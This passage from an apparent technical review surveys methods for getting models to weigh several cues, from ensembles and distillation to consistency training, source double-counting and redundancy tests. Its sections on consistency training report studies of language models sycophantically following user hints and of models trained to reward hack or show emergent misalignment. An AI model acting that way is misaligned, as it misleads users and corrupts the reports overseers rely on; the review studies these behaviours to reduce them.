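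| Agent, tested on levels with randomly placed coins | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent was barely better at reaching the coin than random moves to the right, which reach many coins that lie on the way. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. This is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed. The extra training may also have contributed, because it used levels with randomly placed coins. Training another agent on those levels while it still pursued the right-hand end would have shown how much this mattered.

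ACE was proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues say only that it uses unlabelled data and diversification. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how ACE arrived at the coin hypothesis, how much the result depended on choices made for this game, or whether ACE would find the intended goal in a task with many plausible goals. Having a human choose among the hypotheses helps only if the right one is among them.

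*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACE, which trains a set of classifiers to disagree confidently on some of the unlabelled inputs rather than to be independent on all of them. This should make ACE better suited than DivDis to correlated cues. The paper reports that ACE matches or beats earlier methods when a shortcut predicts every training label, and it includes an early application to language models.

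### Averaging many unreliable cues

Lin and colleagues, who favour diversification over invariant learning, average the outputs of all the models instead of selecting one. In the earlier example of the brown dog on grass, the model misled by the grass gives dog, cow and camel scores of [0.4, 0.6, 0], and the one misled by the fur gives [0.4, 0, 0.6]. The average is [0.4, 0.3, 0.3], so dog scores highest. If the fur had also suggested a cow, both models would have given [0.4, 0.6, 0], and cow would still have scored highest after averaging.

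Their theory makes this precise under strong assumptions:

- There are three equally common classes and unlimited training data.
- Some features always indicate the right class. The others, the spurious ones, do so only in training.
- In the new setting, each spurious feature breaks with probability p, independently of the rest, and then points to one of the three classes at random.
- All features are equally strong and unrelated to each other, with little noise, and a model weights every feature it has learned equally.

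Suppose each of two models has learned two stable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap. A model is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, because that class gets three votes and the right one gets two. If two of them point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the model has a tie and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − 5p³/27. Averaging the models gives four stable features against six spurious ones, and a wrong class wins outright only if at least five of the six point to it and none points to the right class. Lin and colleagues give the average's accuracy as

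1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729.

When p is 0.9, this is 97.3%, compared with 86.5% for each model. (Their own formula for a single model, 1 − p³/9, gives 91.9%. It seems to count the ties but leave out the cases where all three features point to the same wrong class.)

If the spurious features fail together, the benefit disappears. Suppose that with probability p all six switch to the same randomly chosen class. That class is wrong two times in three, and it then beats the right one by three votes to two in each model and by six to four in the average. When p is 0.9, each model is right in only 40% of cases, and so is their average.

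Lin and colleagues tested both situations on handwritten digits. Each image in MultiColorMNIST has 32 coloured patches, and in training the colour of every patch predicts the digit perfectly. In the test images, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p.

| Probability that a patch breaks | First network | Second network | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
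| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Averaging the networks always helped, but they used the patches very unevenly. At p = 0.70, an equal vote among all 32 patches would be right about 98% of the time. When all 32 patches in an image were identical, and so were all right or all wrong together, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

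This evidence supports using many unreliable cues only if they fail separately and point to different wrong answers. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so all the cues that mislead the model point to it. The shortcuts on a chest X-ray may also fail together. Drains, annotations and the direction of the beam all depend on how a hospital treats and examines its patients, so a move to another hospital could change all of them at once.

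### Averaging weights and balancing confidence

Lin and colleagues developed their theory to explain WiSE-FT, which averages the weights, rather than the answers, of the original CLIP network and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, the average accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 63.0% for the combination. The combination was right on many images that both models got wrong. Weight averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch often gives results close to random guessing.

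Averaging weights also changes how much each feature influences the prediction. In Lin and colleagues' model, averaging two networks' outputs gives a feature that both learned twice the influence of a feature that only one learned, and averaging their weights gives it four times the influence. The extra influence helps if the shared features are stable, but it can strengthen a shortcut that both networks learned.

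An overconfident model can dominate the average. If the scores of the model misled by the fur are three times as large, they become [1.2, 0, 1.8], and the average is [0.8, 0.3, 0.9], so the camel wins. In this example, the average is wrong whenever one model's scores are more than twice the other's. The fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident. On one of the altered datasets, it was right 37% of the time, with an average confidence above 70%.

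Lin and colleagues reduced this confidence by fine-tuning on softened labels and on blends of two images, a method they call BANG (balanced averaging). The combined model's average accuracy on the five datasets rose by 1.9 points, to 64.9%. The gain seems to have come mainly from the lower confidence, because dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant gave nearly the same improvement. The BANG result alone couldn't show this, since the new training also improved the fine-tuned model by itself.

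### Mixtures of experts for language

A mixture of experts puts the ensemble inside one model. A router looks at each input x and gives every expert k a weight π_k(x), and the output is

π₁(x) × E₁(x) + … + π_K(x) × E_K(x),

where E_k(x) is the expert's prediction. Honda, Oka and colleagues, in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, train such a mixture for language tasks, with the aim that each expert picks up different features. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where many shared words often indicate "yes" in the training data but not elsewhere.

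The router learns from the same data as the experts, so it may give a high weight to an expert that relies on a shortcut. Honda and colleagues therefore change how the model combines the experts' predictions after training, to guard against the worst case when the shortcuts may have shifted. One simple pessimistic rule would score each answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then choose the answer with the highest score. Suppose an expert that relies on shared words gives "yes" 80%, another gives it 10%, and the router weights them 0.8 and 0.2. The ordinary output is 66% for "yes". Under the pessimistic rule, "yes" scores 10% and "no" scores 20%, so the answer becomes "no".

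Honda and colleagues report that their method made the model significantly more robust to shifts in shortcuts. Tuning the method requires no examples from the new setting, and changes in the router's weights can help to detect a shift. A developer could then keep the ordinary weights for familiar data and switch to the pessimistic rule when the data change. The approach depends on the experts having learned different features, because no way of combining them will help if they all rely on shared words.

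### Whether distillation keeps the diversity

Running many models takes a lot of compute, so developers often distil an ensemble into a single model. In the 2020 paper *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li explain why this can preserve what the ensemble has learned. They assume that each class has several features, such as a car's wheels, windows and headlights, and that any one of them is usually enough to identify the class. A single network learns only some of these features, depending on its random starting weights, and memorises the training images that lack the ones it learned. Averaging the outputs of many networks covers all the features.

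The new model, the student, trains on the ensemble's probabilities instead of plain labels. If a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the networks that use headlights give "cat" a small probability. The student has to learn about headlights to reproduce that probability. Allen-Zhu and Li proved for a simple kind of network that a student can learn the ensemble's features and match its accuracy on new data of the same kind. Their networks learned different features because no feature was much easier to learn than the rest, whereas the digit in Teney and colleagues' collages was.

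A student can learn several cues from an ensemble only if the ensemble's probabilities reflect each cue. Suppose one model follows the drain, another follows the lung edge, and both give every pneumothorax in the training set a probability of 98%. Their average is also 98%, and a student can match it using the drain alone. On an X-ray with a visible lung edge but no drain, the models might give 2% and 98%, for an average of 50%. A student that follows the drain would give 2%, and this mismatch is a strong signal to learn the lung edge. The developer should therefore distil on images where the models disagree, such as unlabelled images from another ward or X-rays with one cue masked.

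Even a student that copied the ensemble perfectly would give 50% on that X-ray, just as it would if both models were unsure. An auditor can see from the original ensemble that two confident models disagree, so the ensemble is worth keeping for checks after the student is deployed.

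## Getting language models to weigh several sources of evidence

For a language model, a cue can be a retrieved passage, a hint from the user, a tool's output, another agent's answer or a line of the model's own reasoning. Training can give an image classifier a fixed weight for each cue because the same few cues usually appear in every image. A language model regularly receives sources that were not in its training data, so it has to judge from the text how much to rely on each one.

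Weighing several sources of evidence takes three separate skills: ignoring cues that carry no evidence, combining cues that do, and not counting copies of one source as several. A model that ignored everything in its prompt would never follow a worthless hint or count a report twice, but it couldn't combine evidence.

Suppose a question has four options, and a user's hints are right 70% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three options. A hint should then multiply the odds of the option it names by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the model had given that option a probability of 40%, the hint should raise it to 82%, but if the model had given it 5%, the hint should raise it only to 27%. A model that weighs hints this way follows some and rejects others, although it can't directly see which are right.

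### Consistency training

Language models often abandon a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, a form of sycophancy. Consistency training tries to prevent this by teaching the model to respond in the same way with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of it on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B:

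- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to give the answer it gave without the hint.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the model's internal activations towards those it has without the hint.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for the attention patterns.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often as it does without the hint.

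All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with a suggested answer placed before each question. Every method made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three-quarters of the effect, and the other two removed about half. The improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of misleading cue, such as a planted earlier answer.

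Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. In the clearest test, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and gave it either the correct answer or a different wrong answer as a hint. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training cut both rates sharply, and the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 percentage points.

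The training data partly explain this, because they gave the models no reason to trust the hints. A model can meet the objective of all four methods by ignoring the hint. The hints were right for only 239 of the 1,213 questions, or 20%, while a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. By the calculation above, such a hint should multiply the odds of the named option by about 0.74, which makes it weak evidence against that option.

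Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that accounted for whether the hint was right. One variant of BCT used the true labels. It kept the model's own answer if that was correct, used the hinted answer if that was correct, and otherwise dropped the question. Another variant moved the targets towards the hinted option, as if the hint had a known chance of being right. Both variants preserved more of the influence of correct hints, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

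The hint's position also mattered. The researchers tested hints before the question, just before the answer options, just after them and at the end of the prompt. When the hint came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints on either model, and BCT made Llama more susceptible than before training. The strength of late hints does not fully explain this, because among hints that had similar effects on the original model, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

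RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on the hint's position. The same seemed true on Gemma, but the trained Gemma model answered "D" on 54% of questions without any hint, and a model that usually answers "D" looks resistant to hints for other letters. Placing the training hints at all four positions made BCT work for hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect for hints at the front.

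In these models, a small set of attention heads that already exists after pretraining carries the influence of hints to the answer. To find out whether consistency training had removed this pathway, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of these heads with their values from the prompt without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore reduced the hint's effect but left the pathway in use.

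These were small models that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first, but the results give good reason to think that weakening one cue does not teach a model to weigh evidence. Rewarding correct answers may work better than rewarding unchanged ones. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with hints that were right half the time. Those models kept their performance when the hint was correct.

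### When the consistent behaviour is the fault

Consistency training takes its targets from the model's own behaviour, so it can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The methods mostly reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples). The most successful methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The methods hardly changed reliance on shortcuts planted in restaurant reviews.

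Some of the methods generate several answers and train the model on the highest-scoring one, such as the one it is most confident in. Africa and Mani proved that this increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the rest are honest. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers gives a sycophantic one 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³) if sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, and 21.6% of the time (0.6³) if they always score lower.

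However, fine-tuning on the model's own outputs without any selection produced much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, so selection was not the main cause of these improvements. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. The sufficiency penalty described earlier for robots is less prone to this problem because its loss still rewards the right action.

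### Combining new evidence with what the model believes

A model's own initial answer is also a cue. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how strongly it counts once a tool or a user has suggested another answer. They modelled the result as

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the new evidence,

where the log-odds compare the suggested answer with an alternative. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, w is 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured. If a model initially favours its own answer by 9 to 1 and w is 0.4, its lead shrinks to 2.4 to 1 before the new evidence has counted at all.

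Because w is above zero, a wrong suggestion is more likely to sway a model that already leaned towards it. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a model prone to answering 137 is especially likely to be misled by a calculator that reports 137. Kawada and Kellis found that errors of this kind lowered performance more steeply than random errors at the same rate. A tool that tends to make the same mistakes as a model is therefore a poor backup for it.

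A model may adopt a bad suggestion even when it can recognise that the suggestion is bad. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions that they had correctly judged invalid when asked to check them separately.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in how 13 models treat the reliability of their sources. In their scenarios, two sources disagree, and the prompt describes how often each has been right before. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two track records did not change how often it chose each answer. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time, and swapping the track records completely reversed its choices.

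Whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol cannot use independence, since it may always have followed the source with the better record. Conflict tests on image models have the same limitation.

More direct training can make a model's confidence depend on the evidence it is given. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same medical cases with different parts of the record, such as the history with or without the imaging. They sampled several answers from each version, recorded how often the model was right, and trained its confidence to match that rate. This reduced the error of the confidence estimates by up to 60%. An estimator trained only on complete records did worse on every measure. The method teaches a model to recognise when it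 cannot answer from the remaining evidence, but not how to answer from a second cue when the first is missing.

### Counting one source several times

When reports share a source, the right weight for each report depends on how closely the reports follow that source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which this weight is known exactly. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two hidden sources whose errors are independent. Each source issues three reports, some of which may misstate what it says. Each report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between errors in reports from the same source varies from 0 to 1.

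At a correlation of 0, the sources are always right and all errors arise in the reports, so the six reports are independent. At a correlation of 1, the reports are perfect copies of two sources that are each right 65% of the time. The table shows how much the evidence is worth. The fifth column assumes a starting probability of 50%. The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

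| Error correlation within a source | Source is right | Report matches its source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability of "yes" after six "yes" reports | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% | 3 independent reports | 97.6% | 0.133 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 80% | 1.70 | 89.2% | 0.154 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 90% | 1.27 | 82.9% | 0.166 |
| 1 | 65% | 100% | 1 | 77.5% | 0.178 |

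A model that treated six copies as six independent reports would be 97.6% confident when it should be 77.5% confident. The lowest achievable error increases down the table because copies contain less information than independent reports, even though the reliability of each report stays the same.

The prompts stated all these probabilities and showed which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer on all but three of their 5,952 attempts. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. It treated three reports that were perfect copies as worth 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna most often repeated the starting probability. With six independent reports, its error was 0.212, slightly worse than the 0.208 it would have got by always repeating the starting probability.

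A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when the later reports are perfect copies of the first, but otherwise it discards useful evidence. With six independent reports, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their error rose by 0.044. The instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were copies. Luna seldom followed the instruction exactly, but its error on independent reports fell by 0.014.

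A gentler note said that copies add nothing but that other reports from the same source may add something. It never raised any of the four models' error by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less with copies than the stronger note did. The best instruction therefore depends on the model and on how closely the reports are related.

In practice, nobody states how correlated the sources are. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) studied medical papers, where one clinical trial can produce several publications. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial, ARISE.

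GPT-5.5 correctly identified the paper from an independent trial in all ten attempts when asked directly. But when it had to assess the claim using the later STRIVE paper, it marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with two other drug treatments. In two further cases, telling the model to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. There are too few cases to generalise much from these rates to other medical papers, but the results show that a model can recognise a shared source and then fail to take account of it.

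Some models also judge independence by superficial signs. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of reprinted news reports, phi4 accepted 21% of claims supported by one report, 62% when the same outlet supplied three copies, and 90% when the copies came from three outlets. Adding a note that all three copies came from one source lowered the last figure only to 82%. When given the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones.

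### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the two nearly perfect models reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had their reasoning modes switched off. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A later run suggests more clearly that reasoning helps. Haiku had been writing some of its working in the visible answer. When a prompt told it not to, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

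In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly with coin tosses. They gave nine models either a list of 64 results or a count of the heads and tails. They then added new tosses and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses the old evidence was worth to it. For example, 48 heads in 64 tosses followed by 4 heads in 16 should give an estimate of 65% for heads on the next toss. A model that treated the first 64 tosses as worth only 20 would estimate 53%.

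Without reasoning, the models weighted 64 tosses as if there were 20 to 53 when they saw the list, and 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they weighted the same evidence as 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

But the models also followed the written count when it was wrong. The reasoning step improved the weighing by reducing all the evidence to one number, but the answer then depended on that number. A second count made differently would give some protection, as long as the model detected when the two disagreed.

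### Agreement among sampled chains

A popular way to check a model's answer is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and takes a vote. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as voting over independently sampled reasoning paths. The errors in these paths may still be correlated, because every path comes from the same model and the same prompt. If the model has misunderstood the question, most of the paths will probably go wrong in the same way.

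Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions of two kinds. On 80% of them, each chain is right 95% of the time. On the other 20%, which contain a trap, each chain is right only 10% of the time. A single chain would be right on 78% of all questions, and a vote among 21 chains would be right on about 80%, because the vote would get almost every trap question wrong. If errors were independent across chains, the vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

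Agreement among chains is misleading in the same way. When five chains all agree, they are wrong 16% of the time, compared with 0.2% if their errors were independent. The error correlation between two chains is 0.67, so by the formula for the effective number of cues, any number of chains is worth at most 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between chains of reasoning is still a useful warning, and voting removes random slips. Agreement is stronger confirmation when the chains differ in something that could cause a shared error, such as the model, the wording of the question or the documents available. Prompting for a different method may not be enough, since both methods can start from the same misreading.

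### Reasoning steps that can be removed

A single chain of reasoning can also contain redundancy, and a common test can make it look as if the model didn't use that reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and called the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". They also presented each sentence alone and called the share that recovered the answer "sufficiency".

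When GPT-5.4 judged whether short film reviews were positive or negative, its reasoning scored 0.1% for necessity and 98.2% for sufficiency. The researchers called such reasoning decorative, meaning the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. On the same task, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.3% for necessity and 1.6% for sufficiency, and they considered its reasoning genuine.

They recognised that a model with several independent routes to an answer might also survive the removal of any one step. They replied that removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of k routes, so necessity should be at most 1/k. Because GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1%, they concluded that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for such a simple task.

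This argument fails for two reasons. First, if necessity is at most 1/k, k is at most 1 divided by necessity, so the formula gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum, and two routes would satisfy it. The second, more basic reason is that disrupting one route does not change the answer if another still works. Suppose a chain contains two routes of three steps each, with no steps in common, and either route is enough to reach the answer. Removing any one of the six steps leaves the other route intact, so necessity is zero. Necessity would approach 1/k if the model picked one route at random and could not fall back on the others, but then the routes would not be redundant.

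One of Basu and Chakraborty's examples looks like redundancy. GPT-5.4 explained its verdict on the review "very, very slow" in several steps: "slow" points to a flaw, extreme slowness is bad, and the reviewer is dissatisfied. Each step supports the answer "negative", so the others are enough when one is missing. But the model could also have decided from the review alone and ignored all the steps. Removing single steps cannot distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that removing single components cannot reveal a complete OR gate in a circuit.

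Removing every step that supports the answer is more informative. If accuracy then stays the same, the model did not need the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty made this kind of comparison by asking for answers without reasoning, and the results support their view in some cases. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one percentage point more accurate on the film reviews without reasoning. However, a model that does not need its reasoning may still use it when it has it. Altering the steps so that they all support the wrong answer would help test this.

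On mathematics problems, reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 94 points, yet removing a single step changed only 1.4% of its answers. Redundant reasoning would produce this result, but the comparison between accuracy with and without reasoning is doubtful. Without reasoning, Kimi scored 3% on the film reviews, where guessing would score about 50%, so it probably wasn't giving answers in a usable form. Its mathematics score without reasoning may have the same problem.

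The disagreement matters in practice because Basu and Chakraborty also propose a training method. It removes a reasoning step at random, rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. Their measure of good reasoning, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), is highest when every step is necessary and none is sufficient. This is the "all cues needed together" pattern, and training towards it would discourage a model from keeping a second route to the answer.

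### Penalties on long reasoning

Efforts to make reasoning shorter can have the same effect. Reasoning models often continue after they have reached an answer, which takes extra time and money. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to discourage repetition before the first correct answer and text after it. This reduced average reasoning length by about 40% on mathematics problems, while accuracy remained competitive.

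Their penalty for text after the answer also applies when that text is a second derivation. If a response reaches the correct answer after 600 tokens and uses another 400 to confirm it by a different method, the penalty cuts its reward by 40%. The training program can compare the first answer with an answer key, but the deployed model can't. The model may therefore learn to stop checking even when a check would have caught an error. The small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the deleted text was of little use on these problems, but it doesn't show how the shorter reasoning would perform on unfamiliar problems where the first method fails more often.

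Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use a measure of shared information to identify repetitive steps, then select training examples with less repetition. They explicitly count a step as repetitive if it reaches the same conclusion through an alternative formulation. Their selection removes paraphrases, which add no evidence, but it can also remove a second calculation that would have exposed a mistake in the first.

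A developer who wants both economy and redundancy could penalise paraphrases but exempt a second derivation that tends to make different errors. The earlier test for independent errors would identify such derivations.

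## Verifying that reliance is spread

After training a model to use several cues, a developer still has to check that it uses them in each individual prediction, because very different models can have the same average score over a dataset. Suppose a pneumothorax model relies on the lung edge in half of the patients and on the missing lung markings in the rest, and guesses when the cue it needs is gone. Deleting either cue leaves it right in 75% of cases. A model that uses both cues in every patient, but is right only 75% of the time when it has just one, would have the same score, even though the first model relies on only one cue in each patient.

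### Two cues under three rules

To test how one prediction depends on two cues, a developer can run the model with both cues, with each cue alone, and with neither. The table shows the results for three kinds of model, where 1 means the model gives its original answer and 0 means it doesn't.

| | Either cue suffices | Both cues needed | Only cue A used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
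| Only A present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from deleting A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from deleting B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If either of two cues, A or B, is enough on its own, deleting one changes nothing, so a developer who ran only single deletions would conclude that the model used neither. Shapley values, which average a cue's contribution over every order of adding the cues, cannot distinguish this redundant model from one that needs both cues. In the redundant model, A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. In the model that needs both, A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. The average is 0.5 in both cases.

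The interaction term does distinguish them:

interaction = result with both − result with A alone − result with B alone + result with neither.

It is −1 when either cue is enough alone and +1 when the model needs both. Isolation tests show this more directly, but they are not enough, because the model may rely on a third cue that nobody listed. Such a model would score 1 in all four runs. It would pass every single-deletion and isolation test on A and B, and only deleting both at once would reveal the third cue. A developer therefore needs single deletions, isolation tests and joint deletions.

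The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a logit starts at 0 and each cue adds 3 to it, whether or not the other cue is present. The interaction in logits is then 0. But the probability is 50% with neither cue, 95.3% with one and 99.8% with both, so the interaction in probability is −0.41. Either cue is enough for a confident answer, so the model is redundant for practical purposes, and a developer who looked only at the logit interaction would miss the redundancy.

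With three or more cues, the Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of a pair's interaction over every combination of the other cues. This average can also mislead. Suppose a model gives its answer when at least two of three cues are present. For A and B, the interaction is +1 without C, because neither is enough alone, and −1 with C, because either is then enough. The average is 0, as it would be for two cues whose effects simply add. Yet this model passes every test that deletes one cue and fails every test that isolates one. The individual results show this, so a developer should keep them alongside any summary.

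With ten cues, deleting each one, isolating each one and deleting every pair takes 65 runs, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

### Testing a single prediction

Every combination of cues can be tested cheaply in short texts. Brom (2026) did this in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* for two models, Laya and Jev, which sort a short request into one of several categories listed alongside it. Brom treated each word as a cue in requests of up to eight words and divided longer requests into eight pieces, so no request needed more than 256 runs. This cost about $0.0006 per request on Jev, a commercial model.

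Two requests to a version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese show why a model's confidence cannot replace such tests. One asked for the time difference between California and New York. The model chose a category with 99.7% probability, almost all of which depended on the word "horária". The other asked for notifications about calendar events. The model was 99.99% confident, and its confidence did not depend on any single word.

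Brom describes the calendar request as a case of redundant evidence. The probability stayed close to its starting value as Brom removed word after word, which would happen if the evidence were redundant, but also if the model favored that category regardless of the request. When Brom gave this version of Laya an empty request, it chose the same category as for the full request in 41.9% of cases, about twice the 20% expected by chance. It usually chose whichever listed category had been most frequent in training. It is therefore essential to also test the model with every word deleted at once.

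Deletion and isolation tests are informative only where the model's answer differs from its default, the answer it gives with all the cues removed. A pneumothorax model that defaults to "healthy" will pass every one of these tests on healthy patients.

Single deletions also ranked the words by importance poorly. For both Laya and Jev, support for the answer fell faster when Brom removed words in order of their Shapley values than in the order given by single deletions. On Laya, Shapley rankings were slightly more accurate when confidence was higher, but the relationship was too weak to use for deciding which explanations to trust.

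### Checking a tool with planted cues

Before trusting a tool for detecting redundancy, a developer should test it on a model with planted cues, where the right result is known. Brom inserted five invented words into Laya's Portuguese training data and set the labels of the examples that contained them. One word determined a category by itself. Two others were interchangeable, and either determined a second category. The last two determined a third category only when they appeared together.

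Laya learned all three rules with an accuracy of at least 96.8%, but it did not always compute them in the expected form. The two interchangeable words had the expected interaction in every test example. The single word had the expected pattern in only 35% to 38% of examples, and the pair that had to appear together had it in only 3% to 6%. Each word of that pair shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4 alone, although the two together added about 17 more. Brom therefore scored the explanation methods only on the interchangeable words.

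| Method | F1 score for the planted redundant pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index for pairs | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, a hierarchical explanation method | 0.889 |
| Comparing each word's effect when deleted with its effect when alone | 0.773 |
| Interaction with all other words removed | 0.632 |
| Brom's own Bayesian model | 0.300 |

The 0.632 is the result for the simple interaction term from the two-cue table. That term was computed from exact probabilities, while the other methods used probabilities rounded to two decimals, as Jev returns them. The Shapley interaction index still did much better, probably because it averages over many versions of the request and does not depend on the nearly empty ones.

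Brom suspects that rounding explains the failure of the Bayesian model. If deleting a word lowers the log-odds from 10 to 6, the rounded probability is 1.00 both before and after. On Jev, this left 58% to 67% of the words and pieces with no measurable upper limit on their effect. In 60% to 70% of decisions, Brom could be certain that at least one of them supported the answer, but could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%. An auditor who sees only rounded outputs therefore learns much less from deletion tests than one who has the model itself.

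The planted pair is good evidence that the index and HEDGE can find redundancy in this model, but not that they can recognise the other two kinds of cue. A developer who repeats the check should plant the cues in a copy of the model, then use isolation tests and joint deletions to confirm that the copy learned the intended rule before scoring the tool.

### Counting how many groups of evidence must fail

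A prediction can survive the loss of one cue and still be fragile. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, propose a record for each prediction that describes how it fails as evidence goes missing. They designed it for data in tables, where a group of evidence is usually one original field, such as income. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its strongest rival.
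2. Replace each group alone with its average from the training data, and rank the groups by how much the margin falls.
3. Replace the groups one after another in that order, usually up to ten. The flip budget is the number of groups replaced when the answer first changes.
4. Average the share of the margin lost over all the steps, including the start. This is the collapse.
5. Weaken the evidence by degrees in several ways, and record the lowest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the answer changes.

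The fragility score combines the results:

u = (collapse + 1/flip budget + average of 1/severity) / 3

fragility = 1 − e^(−u).

A type of weakening that never changes the answer adds nothing to the average. Suppose a margin of 4 falls to 3, 1 and −1 as three groups fail in turn. Including the starting point, the model has lost 0%, 25%, 75% and 125% of its margin, so the collapse is 0.56. The flip budget is 3, which contributes 0.33. If the only type of weakening tested changes the answer at a severity of 0.5, it contributes 2. Then u is 0.97 and the fragility score is 0.62. Partial failure often contributes the most to the score, because 1/severity is at least 1 whenever the answer changes, while 1/flip budget is at most 1.

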